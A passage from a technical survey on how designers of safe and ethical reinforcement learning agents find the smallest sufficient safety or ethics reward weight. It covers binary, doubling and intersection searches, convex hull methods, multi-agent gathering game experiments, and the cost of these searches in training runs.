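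Doubling avoids this problem. The designer starts training at a small weight, such as 1, and doubles it after every failure. If the threshold is 2.4, the trials at 1 and 2 fail and the trial at 4 passes, which gives a bracket from 2 to 4 with both ends tested. A threshold of 300 would take ten trials, ending at 512. If the first trial fails and the learner makes no mistakes, doubling never tries a weight more than twice the threshold. This helps with neural networks, which may learn badly when rewards are very large.

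If the designer has set a safety limit and already has a policy that stays well within it, a short calculation gives an upper end without any training. Let $T_{\text{safe}}$ be that policy's task return and $m$ its safety margin, the amount by which its expected cost falls below the limit. Now measure every policy's cost relative to the limit, which changes all the scalarised returns at a given weight by the same amount and so leaves the ranking alone. The safe policy scores $T_{\text{safe}} + wm$. A policy that breaks the limit scores less than its task return, which is at most $T_{\max}$, the highest task return of any policy. No unsafe policy can therefore be optimal once

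$$w \ge \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\text{safe}}}{m}$$

In the car example with a cost limit of 2, waiting for a wide gap has a task return of 5 and an expected cost of 0.5, so its margin is 1.5. The highest task return is 10, so the formula gives $(10 - 5)/1.5 \approx 3.3$. If we use the policy of staying far behind instead, which has a task return of 1 and a margin of 2, the formula gives 4.5. Both bounds are well above the true threshold of 0.5, but a loose bound adds few training runs, because doubling the width of the bracket adds only one.

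*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) proves a tighter bound, in which the best task return within the limit replaces $T_{\max}$. For the car, that return is 8, and the bound falls from 3.3 to 2. The designer seldom knows this return before solving the problem, so the paper suggests a cruder bound based on the range of possible rewards.

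The formula doesn't work for a designer who wants the highest possible safety return, because no policy can exceed that standard, so the margin is zero. But a test on a trained agent normally allows some shortfall, and the allowed shortfall can serve as the margin. Suppose the designer of the Public Civility Game accepts any policy whose total ethical return is within 0.5 of the Ethical policy's. The margin is then 0.5, and the upper end is $(4.67 - 0.59)/0.5 \approx 8.2$. This is more than ten times the threshold, but bringing the upper end down to 1 would take only about three extra trials.

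### When each trial gives an exact answer

Binary search is most reliable when the designer can calculate the best policy at each weight. *Integrated Push-and-Pull Update Model for Goal-Oriented Effective Communication* describes an engineering problem where this is possible, with examples such as remote monitoring of a patient whose doctor has other duties. A sensing agent decides at each moment whether to send an update on the patient's condition, and a second agent, on the doctor's side, decides when to ask for one. Each agent tries to get as many useful updates through as it can within a limit on its costs.

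The algorithm first solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier of zero and stops if the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find the smallest multiplier that keeps the cost within the limit. At each step, it runs value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state until the values settle.

In the main simulation, the sensing agent's problem has 20 states and the other agent's has 550, so each trial takes little computation and the algorithm can continue until the bracket is no wider than 0.0001. This would take 17 trials if the upper end started at 10. The algorithm also requires the probability of every change of state, and the agents estimate the missing probabilities during 100,000 time slots before the search begins.

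Ying and colleagues prove how many steps bisection needs in a wider class of problems with a safety limit. Their agent receives a small bonus for entropy, the randomness in its choice of actions. Without the bonus, the best policy's expected cost jumps at certain weights, and the limit may fall inside a jump. With the bonus, each weight has a single best policy, and both the policy and its expected cost change gradually as the weight rises. Some weight therefore meets the limit exactly, unless the expected cost is already within the limit at a weight of zero.

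The search starts with a bracket from 0 to $C$, where $C$ is their bound on the multiplier. At each midpoint the algorithm computes a nearly optimal policy and measures the gap between its expected cost and the limit. If the cost is well below the limit, the algorithm keeps the lower half of the bracket, and if it is well above, the upper half. It stops when the gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$, which here is a tolerance on cost rather than on the weight. The theorem puts the number of steps at no more than

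$$\log_2\frac{\ell C}{\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\ell$ limits how fast the expected cost can change as the weight changes. Each step halves the maximum distance between the midpoint and the right weight, so it also halves the largest possible difference between their expected costs.

The constant $\ell$ can be very large, but the bound on the number of steps grows only with its logarithm. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy bonus of 0.1 and a guarantee that every state receives at least 1% of the agent's discounted visits, the formula gives an $\ell$ of about 5.6 million. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is then 33 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes $\ell$ about a thousand times larger but adds only ten steps. The number of learning iterations within each step also grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so the total work grows with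 the square of that logarithm.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- At least one policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition.
- Strong duality must hold, which means that choosing the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly.
- Every state must have a minimum share of visits under every policy, which a random starting state can ensure.
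- The problem must have finitely many states and actions, a single limit, and exact calculation of every policy's returns.

The last assumption is the furthest from ordinary practice, because an agent that learns from experience only estimates its returns. Ying and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold when returns are estimated. Their algorithm can also stop above or below the limit, so a designer who can't accept any excess would have to give it a slightly tighter limit than the real one.

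### Approximate embedding

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2023 multi-agent method also needs exact answers. It uses Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state and provably finds the best policy under the right conditions. It also assumes that agents can observe the whole environment and that each has a policy that is best whatever the others do. The researchers tested it on a two-agent gathering game on a 3-by-4 grid.

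Mayoral Macau and colleagues replaced Q-learning with deep learning in 2024 so that they could use the original game's map of 16 by 32 cells. They called the result approximate embedding. Several agents learn at once, so the method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. It has three stages:

1. Train a reference policy that behaves ethically.
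2. Search for a weight just large enough to make newly trained agents behave like the reference.
3. Build the final environment with that weight in its reward.

The 2024 version uses the policy trained at the large weight of 10 as its reference policy. The 2025 version instead uses lexicographic learning, with ethics ranked above the task, so there is no need to guess a large weight.

The 2024 search raises the weight in steps, starting with a training run at zero, which gives a selfish policy. For each agent, it then calculates the ratio from the threshold formula, which is the task return gained by being selfish divided by the ethical return lost. It takes the largest ratio, adds a small amount $\delta$ and trains again at that weight. If the new policy doesn't match the reference, it replaces the selfish policy and the search repeats the calculation. The weight may rise by as little as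 $\delta$ each time, so a search from 0 to 10 with $\delta = 0.1$ could take 100 training runs, though Mayoral Macau and colleagues expected far fewer in practice. The 2025 version uses binary search instead, which takes six runs to narrow the same range to a width of 0.2.

### The first Gathering Game experiments

In the 2024 version of the Ethical Gathering Game, efficient agents always succeed in picking up an apple, while inefficient ones usually fail. Agents can put apples in a shared donation box or take them out. An agent gains one unit of task reward for every apple it gets, and loses one for every apple it donates and for every step it spends with too few apples to survive. Taking an apple from the box without needing it carries an ethical penalty of 1.

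The researchers used a smaller 16 by 16 map with three agents, one of them efficient, and the full map with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent saw only the 9 by 9 cells around it and needed 15 apples to survive. The agents learned with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent trains its own neural networks and changes its policy in small steps. Every training run lasted 80,000 episodes of 500 steps, or 40 million steps in total.

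On the full map, the calculation for one of the efficient agents is:

$$\frac{-125.33 - (-164.65)}{15.33 - (-0.28)} \approx 2.5$$

The other efficient agent needs a weight of only 2.1. The three inefficient agents need no ethical weight because they receive donations under the reference policy and so earn more task return. The researchers added a small margin and trained at 2.6. On the smaller map, the same calculation gave 2.78, and they trained at 2.8.

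Both searches stopped there, after three training runs each, including the reference run. The algorithm formally requires the new policy to be identical to the reference, but two deep learning runs almost never produce identical policies, so the researchers compared the results instead. On the full map, the efficient agents' ethical returns were 20.93 and 15.95, against 20.92 and 15.33 for the reference. Agents trained at the new weights committed no unethical acts in 1000 simulations. The donation box was full at the end of 95% of episodes on the full map, compared with 96% for the reference. At a weight of zero, the box was never full and at least one agent died in every episode.

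These results are good evidence that 2.6 and 2.8 were large enough for this learning algorithm, but weaker evidence that they were close to the minimum, because each search tested no weight between zero and its result. The calculation also depends on the quality of the reference policy. On the full map, both efficient agents earned more task return at 2.6 than under the reference, with no loss of ethical return. If their returns replace the reference's in the formula, the largest weight drops from 2.5 to about 1.5. On the smaller map, the same substitution raises it from 2.78 to 3.04. Differences between single training runs can evidently change the estimate a lot.

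The formula also compares the case where every agent is ethical with the case where every agent is selfish. An equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by becoming selfish while the others stay ethical, and that gain may be different. The calculated weight must therefore be checked with a new training run.

### What deep learning takes away

With exact solutions, a failed trial proves that the weight is too small. A failed deep learning run may instead mean that training went wrong at a weight that was large enough. A pass is uncertain too, since another run at the same weight might end differently. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a shorter account of the full-map experiment, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) state that the resulting environment has no theoretical guarantee of producing ethical agents, and they rely on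 the experimental results instead.

Having several agents weakens the theory further. The proof that safety never falls as the weight rises compares policies that maximise a single total, but in the gathering game each agent maximises its own return, and its best choice depends on what the others do. In their 2025 paper on binary search, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore assume that a sufficient weight exists, and argue from this that all smaller weights fail and all larger ones work. Binary search requires this to be true, but they don't prove it for such games.

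There may also be more than one equilibrium at the same weight. Their definition of an ethical environment requires at least one equilibrium to be ethical, not all of them, so agents trained by somebody else could settle into an unethical one even at a weight that passed the test.

### The binary search experiments

The 2025 paper used five agents on a map of the original size, with more than $10^{64}$ possible states. Each agent needed 40 apples to survive. An efficient agent now had an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and an inefficient one 15%. There were two environments, one with two efficient agents and the other with four.

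For the trials, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). During training, a shared network that sees every agent's observations judges how well things are going, but each agent acts only on what it sees itself. The search began with a bracket from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 0.2. The final brackets determine the whole sequence of trials:

| Trial | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
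|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 passes | 5 passes |
| 2 | 2.5 passes | 2.5 passes |
| 3 | 1.25 fails | 1.25 fails |
| 4 | 1.875 fails | 1.875 passes |
| 5 | 2.1875 fails | 1.5625 fails |
| 6 | 2.34375 fails | 1.71875 passes |

The search never tested its upper end of 10, but this did no harm because the first trial passed in both environments. With two efficient agents, the search reached its answer of 2.5 on the second trial, and the next four trials only ruled out smaller weights. The answer therefore depends on one successful training run at that weight.

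To check the weights 2.5 and 1.71875, the researchers trained new agents at each with IPPO, a useful test because the environment is meant to work with learning algorithms its designer didn't choose. They evaluated the new agents and the reference policies over 2000 episodes.

| Measure | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found | 2.5 | 1.71875 |
| Total ethical return, reference policy | 40.2 | 29.1 |
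| Total ethical return, new agents | 37.8 | 29.3 |
| Survival of the whole group, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Survival of the whole group, new agents | 100% | 98% |
| Survival of the whole group, trained at weight 0 | 10% | 66% |

The new agents also behaved as the designers intended. In the environment with four efficient agents, those four donated their surplus apples, and agents took apples from the box only when they had too few to survive. Each environment took seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. In their driving paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that earlier embedding methods require a lot of computation.

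The weakest part of the search is its pass test, which accepts any trial whose total ethical return is within 4 of the reference's. Ignoring discounting, a difference of 4 equals almost six donations or four unjustified withdrawals per episode. It is about 10% of the reference total with two efficient agents and 14% with four. The allowance has to cover differences between training runs, but the paper doesn't report how large these are. Chance variation between test episodes is too small to justify such a wide allowance, since averaging over 2000 episodes gives each agent's mean ethical return to within a few tenths.

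Summing the agents' returns can also hide a change in how they treat one another. With four efficient agents, the new agents' total ethical return was almost exactly the reference total. But the one inefficient agent's task return fell from −7.9 to −18.1, while the efficient agents' average rose from 18.8 to 19.9. The researchers found that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the inefficient one. The inefficient agent still survived in nearly every episode, and the test could not have detected the difference because it uses only ethical returns.

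## Searches that use measured returns, and exact computation from the convex hull

Binary search uses only whether the policy from each training run passed the test, but the test usually produces more information. A designer who runs the policy for many episodes can record its average task reward, $T$, and its average safety reward, $S$, separately. These averages determine the line $T + wS$, which gives the policy's score at every weight $w$, including weights at which nobody has trained an agent.

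Two lines also suggest which weight to try next. An unsafe policy and a safe one have equal scalarised returns at

$$w = \frac{T_{\text{unsafe}} - T_{\text{safe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

This weight is the ratio from the threshold formula for a single pair of policies. It is the threshold unless another policy scores higher at the same weight. In that case, a perfect learner trained at this weight will find such a policy, which gives the designer a new line.

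### Two lines and their intersection

In 2020 Khairy and colleagues used this idea to build Gradient-Aware Search, an algorithm for problems with a safety limit. "Gradient" here means the slope of a line. The algorithm adds the weight times the limit to the scalarised return, which raises the slope of every line by the same amount. This doesn't change how the policies rank at each weight or the weights at which their lines cross. But the lines of policies that break the limit now slope down, and those of policies that meet it slope up or stay flat. The upper envelope becomes a valley whose lowest point is at the smallest weight that satisfies the limit.

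In the example of the car and the cyclist, with a limit of 1 on expected cost, the four lines become $10 - 5w$ for overtaking at speed, $8 - w$ for overtaking slowly, $5 + 0.5w$ for waiting for a wide gap and $1 + w$ for staying far behind. The search begins with one policy from each side of the valley: overtaking at speed, which is best at a weight of 0, and staying far behind, which is best at any very large weight. Their lines meet where $10 - 5w = 1 + w$, so the first trial weight is $w = 1.5$.

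| Trial weight | Height at which the two lines meet | Best policy at that weight | Its height | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Overtakes slowly | 6.5 | no |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | Waits for a wide gap | 6.75 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | Both of these, tied | 6 | one of the two |

At a weight of 1.5, the best policy is overtaking slowly, which breaks the limit, so its line replaces the line for overtaking at speed. The new pair of lines meets at 3.5. The best policy there is waiting for a gap, which respects the limit, so its line replaces the line for staying far behind. The next pair meets at 2, and no policy has a line above the meeting point, so the threshold is exactly 2. A binary search starting from a bracket of 0 to 100 would need 14 trials to get within 0.01 of it.

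Khairy and colleagues stop the search when the height at a new trial is within a small tolerance of the lowest height so far. In this example, the rule requires a second solve at 2. The rule could also end the search too early if two trials on opposite sides of the valley had the same height. With a limit of 0.875 instead of 1, the trials at 1.5 and 3.5 both have a height of 6.3125, and the search would end there, although the bottom of the valley is still at 2. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely, and comparing each trial's height with the height at which the two lines meet prevents the early stop.

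The same procedure works for a designer who wants the safety-first policy. The safe line then never changes, because no policy is safer, and the search replaces only the unsafe line. For the car, the search tries weights of 1.5, 3.5 and 8, and 8 is the threshold. The stepwise search that Mayoral Macau and colleagues used in the gathering game follows this pattern, with their reference policy as the fixed safe line.

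### The grid-world test

Khairy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot crossing a 20-by-20 grid (400 states) with 30 obstacles, where shorter routes pass closer to the obstacles. The robot loses 1 per step for fuel and earns 200 for reaching the goal, and hitting an obstacle adds 200 to the safety cost. It moves in a random direction 5% of the time. Under a strict limit of 5 on expected safety cost, the robot took a long route around the obstacles and reached the goal in 99.90% of 2000 trials. Under a limit of 160, it went between the obstacles and reached the goal in 76.85%.

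Gradient-Aware Search needed fewer trial weights than binary search at every level of accuracy, whether the initial range ended at 1,000 or at 100,000. The larger range should add six or seven trials to a binary search. It should make no difference to a search that uses intersections, because the same policy, and therefore the same line, is best at both upper ends. A designer who uses intersections can therefore start from a very large weight, provided that the solver still gives exact answers there, which a neural network might not.

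The comparison with gradient updates was closer. These updates adjust the multiplier in small steps while the values are still being computed. Khairy and colleagues counted the total number of value iterations as they varied the starting multiplier and how quickly the steps shrink. Gradient updates needed fewer iterations than Gradient-Aware Search with some settings and more with others. A designer doesn't know the good settings beforehand, and finding them also takes computation.

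Khairy and colleagues also solved the problem by linear programming, using the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi returned a multiplier of 68.33 and an objective of 15216.83. Gradient-Aware Search returned 90.08 and 15184.57, which is better because the aim is to minimise the objective. The objectives differ by only 0.2%, but the multipliers differ by a quarter, which matters for safety. Between the two multipliers, the objective falls by about 1.5 per unit. The curve is convex, so it is at least that steep at 68.33, and the policy that is optimal there exceeds the limit by at least 1.5 units of expected cost. One collision costs 200, so the excess may be small.

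Khairy and colleagues conclude that general-purpose solvers may struggle with constrained problems, but one wrong answer is weak evidence for this. The problem is a linear program, which has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in, so numerical tolerances or solver settings may well have caused the error.

Their other experiment, with 3,025 states, shows no sign of the problem. In it, a solar-powered drone relays data to people on the ground. The drone charges faster above the clouds but gives better coverage lower down, and it must end with more energy in its battery than it started with. Both methods found the same multiplier, 0.030786, and the same objective. Gurobi's values for individual states were less accurate, with errors of up to 1.16, but this may be harmless, since solving a linear program doesn't require exact values for states that the drone never reaches.

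The algorithm needs the probability of every change of state. Khairy and colleagues left a version that learns from experience to future work. The algorithm also handles only one limit at a time. For several limits, they suggest adjusting the multipliers in turn, but they did not test this. It could fail because the valley becomes a surface with creases, and the search can stop at a point on a crease where changing any one multiplier leads no lower, even though a lower point exists elsewhere.

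### The intersection search of 2024

Four years later, *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* presented essentially the same method, describing it as the first of its kind. It differs in its stopping rule, which compares the computed return with the height at which the lines meet, and in how it gets the upper line. Its agent watches two changing processes and decides when to send an update over an unreliable channel, with a limit on the share of time it spends transmitting. An agent that never transmits stays within the limit and its costs are easy to calculate, so it provides the upper line and the search needs no upper weight.

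In the main test the limit was 0.4. Bisection over a range of 0 to 100 took 17 iterations to reach a width of 0.001, and intersection search took four. The published transmission rates are detailed enough to reconstruct those four trials:

| Trial multiplier | Share of time spent transmitting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | 0.17 | within the limit |
| 8.5 | 0.58 | breaks the limit |
| 11.5 | 0.34 | within the limit |
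| 10 | 0.34, tied with 0.58 | no higher line, so the search ends |

The algorithm also solves the problem once at a multiplier of zero, and twice more, once on each side of the answer, to get the two policies it mixes. That makes seven solves in total, still far fewer than 17.

Each trial either finds a new piece of the envelope or ends the search, so an envelope with $W$ pieces needs at most $W - 1$ trials. The envelope in this test had six pieces. According to the 2024 paper, $W - 1$ is much smaller than the number of bisection steps, but this holds only if the designer demands extreme precision or the envelope has few pieces. A large problem may have thousands of pieces, and an intersection may remove less than half of the bracket. A cautious designer could try the midpoint next whenever that happens.

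### When the returns are only estimates

Both algorithms assume a perfect learner and exact returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning has neither, and errors in learning have different effects from errors in measuring returns.

Measurement error is the easier of the two errors to reduce. Overtaking slowly has a 1% chance of a collision with a penalty of 50, so the car's safety return varies widely between journeys. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 takes about 2,500 test journeys. An error of that size can move the estimated crossing between overtaking slowly and waiting for a gap from 2 to as low as 1.9 or as high as 2.1. The crossing between waiting for a gap and staying far behind is more sensitive to error because their safety returns differ by only 0.5. The same error in that difference can move the estimate from 8 to as low as 6.7 or as high as 10. Running more test journeys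 reduces the error and takes much less computation than more training.

A failed training run does more damage. If the learner finds an unsafe policy with less task return than it could have had, the lines cross too early, so the suggested weight is too low. A poor safe policy makes the suggested weight too high. As in binary search, the last trial is the hardest for the learner, and here two policies tie exactly at the weight being tried.

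Measured returns can, however, expose some of these failures, which a pass or fail result cannot. Suppose the car's designer, with a limit of 1, has already found the policy of waiting for a gap, and then trains at a weight of 2.5. The run goes badly and produces slow overtaking, which breaks the limit. Binary search would treat 2.5 as too small, although the true threshold is 2. But slow overtaking scores $8 - 2 \times 2.5 = 3$ at this weight, while waiting for a gap scores 3.75. Since the designer already has a better policy than the one the run produced, the failure is not evidence that 2.5 is too small. A safety return that drops when the weight rises is also a warning of a bad run, if the drop is larger than the measurement error.

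The intersection formula therefore remains useful for choosing the next trial and checking old ones, but the exact stopping rule no longer works. It ends the search when two numbers are equal, and two estimated averages almost never are. A practical version needs a tolerance wider than the noise, and the designer should train at least once more, slightly above the estimated threshold. The 2024 paper includes a version for unknown environments, which learns a policy by Q-learning at each multiplier and estimates the policy's costs by running it. The paper reports good convergence with a suitable learning rate, on a problem with 81 states.

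### Earlier work on mapping the weights

Researchers had explored the range of weights for years to find every policy on the convex hull before anyone asked for the smallest safe weight.

*Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, 2014) describes a simple method that closely resembles binary search. It starts by training a policy at each end of the weight range. If the two policies have the same returns, both are optimal at every weight in between, and the interval needs no more training. Otherwise the method trains at the midpoint and treats each half in the same way. Binary search for a safety weight would continue into only one of the halves.

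The main test was a game in which a submarine looks for treasure, and the larger treasures lie further away. Ten policies are each optimal for some trade-off between time and treasure. The tree search found all ten in under 100 solves, whereas random sampling of weights had found only eight after 1000. One policy was optimal for much of the range of weights, so random sampling kept finding it again.

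Because the method always tries midpoints, it can refine a boundary forever without ruling out another policy there. Trying intersections instead would settle this. With exact solves, the full map would take 19 runs: two at the ends, eight to find the other policies and nine to confirm the boundaries.

When Van Moffaert and colleagues added a depth penalty to the same game as a third objective, a single policy covered 95% of the possible weights. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.001, about half a million in total, still missed three of the ten policies. The tree search found all ten, but needed many more solves than with two objectives. Splitting a region takes one new solve with two objectives, five with three and 19 with four. Some trials close to a boundary also gave the wrong policy because learning had not fully converged.

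### Computing the whole hull at once

A designer who knows the environment's probabilities can avoid repeated trials. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes an algorithm that finds the best policies for all weights in one computation. Later authors call it Convex Hull Value Iteration.

Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the best return obtainable from there. It repeatedly updates that number by adding each action's immediate reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states, and keeping the largest result. Convex Hull Value Iteration keeps a set of points for each state, and each point has a task return and a safety return. It calculates new points the same way, but keeps every point that is best for at least one choice of weights.

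A small invented example shows the step. A car is about to turn into a road that is equally likely to be wide or narrow. On a wide road it can drive fast, with returns of 7 for the task and −1 for safety, or slowly, with 6 and 0. On a narrow road it can overtake a cyclist, with 5 and −3, or wait, with 1 and 0. There are four combinations:

| Wide road | Narrow road | Average task return | Average safety return | Best for $w$ |
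|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | Overtakes | 6 | −2 | below 1 |
| Drives slowly | Overtakes | 5.5 | −1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |
| Drives fast | Waits | 4 | −0.5 | never |
| Drives slowly | Waits | 3.5 | 0 | above 1.33 |

Driving fast is the better choice only when the weight is below 1, and waiting only when it is above 1.33, so no weight makes it best to do both. The algorithm discards that combination and passes the other three back to the preceding state. Without this pruning, the number of combinations in each set would multiply at every step.

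Van Moffaert and colleagues criticised the algorithm for its computationally heavy operations on sets of points, which they thought would make large problems and problems with many objectives very demanding to solve.

### Optimal embedding

The exact method Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2021 starts from this computation. Their ethical objective has two parts, norms and praiseworthy acts, and one weight can serve for both. The algorithm therefore computes only the part of the hull where the two weights are equal, which they call the partial convex hull.

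It then sorts the policies on this partial hull by their ethical returns and selects those with the highest return on both parts. The selection includes every ethical-optimal policy because all of them lie on the hull.

What remains is to find the weight. In each state $s$, the selected policy must score higher than every other policy $\pi$ on the partial hull:

$$T^*(s) + w\,S^*(s) > T_\pi(s) + w\,S_\pi(s)$$

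Here $S$ is the sum of the two ethical returns. With $n$ policies and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states there are about $n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ of these inequalities, but $w$ is the only unknown. Each inequality sets a minimum for $w$, and the largest minimum is the threshold.

Computing the hull takes almost all the time. Convex Hull Value Iteration takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 5 times as long for the three policies of the Public Civility Game, 53 times for 14 policies and 10,000 times for 1,000 policies.

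Computing the convex hull takes more computation than finding a single safety weight requires. Intersection search can use the same known probabilities, finds an equally exact threshold for a given starting state, and needs at most about $n$ ordinary solves. Binary search needs fewer if $n$ is large and a small tolerance is acceptable. Each ordinary solve gives the best action in every state, so either search can check that the agent behaves well wherever it starts. Computing the hull is worthwhile when the designer wants several answers, such as thresholds for many safety limits or weights for several values at once.

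### Several values in order of rank

Suppose a car should put safety first, then its passengers' comfort, then its arrival time. This ordering needs two weights, and binary search no longer works in its simple form because a failed trial doesn't show which weight to raise. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, extended optimal embedding to this case. The journal version is *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026).

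Suitable weights always exist in a finite problem, and the proof adds one value at a time. For the car, the first step is to choose a weight on comfort that puts comfort ahead of arrival time. The next is to merge those two into one reward and choose a weight on safety that puts safety ahead of the merged reward. The argument works for any number of values and implies that the best policy under any ranking lies on the convex hull.

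Many sets of weights can make the right policy optimal. In a one-step example with four actions, weights of 10, 1 and 100 pick out the right action, and so do 3, 1 and 4. The algorithm chooses among them by linear programming. It fixes the weight of the agent's own task at 1 and requires the right policy's scalarised return to exceed that of every other policy on the hull by a small margin. Among the weights that satisfy this, it chooses those that give the right policy the lowest scalarised return, on the assumption that rewards cost the designer money.

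The demonstration is a small simulated street with two pedestrians who move unpredictably and some bumpy ground. The hull has 14 policies. A car that optimizes only for its task earns 10 and collects penalties of 27.5 for safety and comfort together. The right policy earns 6 and collects no penalties. The program returned weights of 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a simple Q-learning agent trained with them learned the right policy. The weights don't show how the values rank, because they depend on the units of the rewards. Safety and comfort both rank above the task but have smaller weights.

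It is doubtful whether these are the smallest weights. The right policy receives no penalties, so its scalarised return is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort are. The program is therefore minimising a constant, and does not favour small weights over large ones. A designer who wants small weights because they make learning easier would have to minimise something else, such as the sum of the weights.

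Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the computing time in an artificial environment called WalkRoom, a grid with as many dimensions as there are objectives. Moving along a dimension incurs a penalty on the matching objective. They varied the number of objectives from two to nine and the length of each side from two to nine cells, and ran each of the 64 combinations ten times on a 12-core computer. Half of the combinations took at most ten seconds, and 13 took more than ten hours. The times for grids with sides of seven cells show how the cost grows:

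| Objectives | States | Time for the hull | Time per state | Time for the other two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 2.9 milliseconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes | 5.9 milliseconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21 milliseconds | 0.013 seconds |

From four objectives to seven, the total time rises about 3,000-fold. Much of this increase occurs because each objective added in the test also multiplies the number of states by seven. The time per state rises about ninefold. Selecting the policy and solving the linear program take almost no time, so a designer who changes the ranking of the values can reuse the hull and get new weights almost immediately. The 2026 article reports that a different ranking leads to different behaviour in the driving example.

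We can learn little from these measurements about the ordinary case of one task and one safety reward, because the largest grid with two objectives had only 81 states. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that a known benchmark with three objectives and almost 700,000 states would take five hours, but they base this on the run with seven objectives, so the true time is probably much shorter. The number of states is the bigger obstacle, because the algorithm stores a set of points for every state and the larger gathering game has more than $10^{64}$ states.

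## What the search costs in training runs

In an environment as large as the gathering game, the designer has to train an agent at each trial weight, so the resources the search needs depend mainly on the number of training runs.

### Counting the runs

Some costs arise once, and others arise at every weight:

$$\text{total cost} = (r + b + k\,s\,a)\,C_{\text{run}} + (r + b + k\,s)\,n\,C_{\text{episode}}$$

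Here $r$ is the number of runs for the reference policy, and $b$ is the number needed to find a bracket, for example by doubling. The search then tries $k$ weights with $s$ random seeds at each. A seed sets the starting point of a program's random number generator, so runs with different seeds begin with different networks and have different experiences. Some runs go so badly that the designer discards and restarts them, and $a$ is the average number of attempts per usable run. Each finished policy gets $n$ test episodes. The two $C$s are the costs of one training run and one test episode.

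The binary search in the gathering game took seven runs, with $r = 1$, $b = 0$, $k = 6$ and $s = a = 1$. In their driving paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that learning in complex settings often takes several attempts. A more careful search with the same six trials, but with three seeds per weight and one run in four discarded, would take 25 runs in total.

### Grid or binary search

On a range from 0 to 100 with a tolerance of 0.5, a grid takes 200 runs and binary search takes eight. A designer who works up the grid from zero and stops at the first pass may need far fewer than 200. If the threshold is 2.4, the fifth run passes. But when the threshold is high, this method is slow and more likely to stop too soon by chance. With a threshold of 50, the designer trains at 99 insufficient weights first, and a mistaken pass at any of them ends the search.

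In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on eight standard tasks. On each task they tested a grid of 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per weight, for a total of 2,000 runs. The whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time, or about 23 hours per run.

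For a single task, the grid took 250 runs, or about 5,700 core-hours. A binary search over the same 25 weights would need five trials of ten seeds each, or 50 runs. But the grid shows the whole trade-off between return and cost, so a designer can read off a weight for any safety limit. Separate binary searches for about five limits would take as many runs as the grid.

### Where the figure of 85.71% comes from

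Mayoral-Macau and colleagues attribute 85.71%, or six sevenths, of the computation in approximate embedding to the binary search. The original experiments have six search runs for every reference run, so the figure is a share of training runs, not of measured computing time.

The search accounts for a similar share of simulated steps. The search runs averaged 70 million steps each. If each reference policy took the reported 80 million, the search used 420 of 500 million steps, or 84%. The paper gives 420 million as the total, which seems to leave out the reference run.

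The search's share of training runs depends on the settings. A tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.2 would require eight trials and raise the share to 89%, while training three seeds at each of the original six weights would raise it to 95%. The earlier search by Mayoral Macau and colleagues, which calculated its next weight from measured returns, needed two runs besides the reference, a share of 67%. In the binary search experiments, a method that kept the reference run but removed the search would need one training run instead of seven.

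### Why a sufficient weight can fail its test

These counts assume that every trial correctly shows whether its weight is sufficient. If a sufficient weight fails because training went wrong, binary search discards the half of the bracket that contains the threshold.

The length of training can affect whether a method appears safe. In one task from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of fast simulated safety tasks, a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit. Three of four safe learning methods exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four were within it at the end. These methods control costs as they learn, so a run with a fixed weight might behave differently, but stopping any run early carries a similar risk of misjudging its safety.

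Results also vary between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how precisely they could estimate the average reward and cost from a few seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still around ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned anything useful. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

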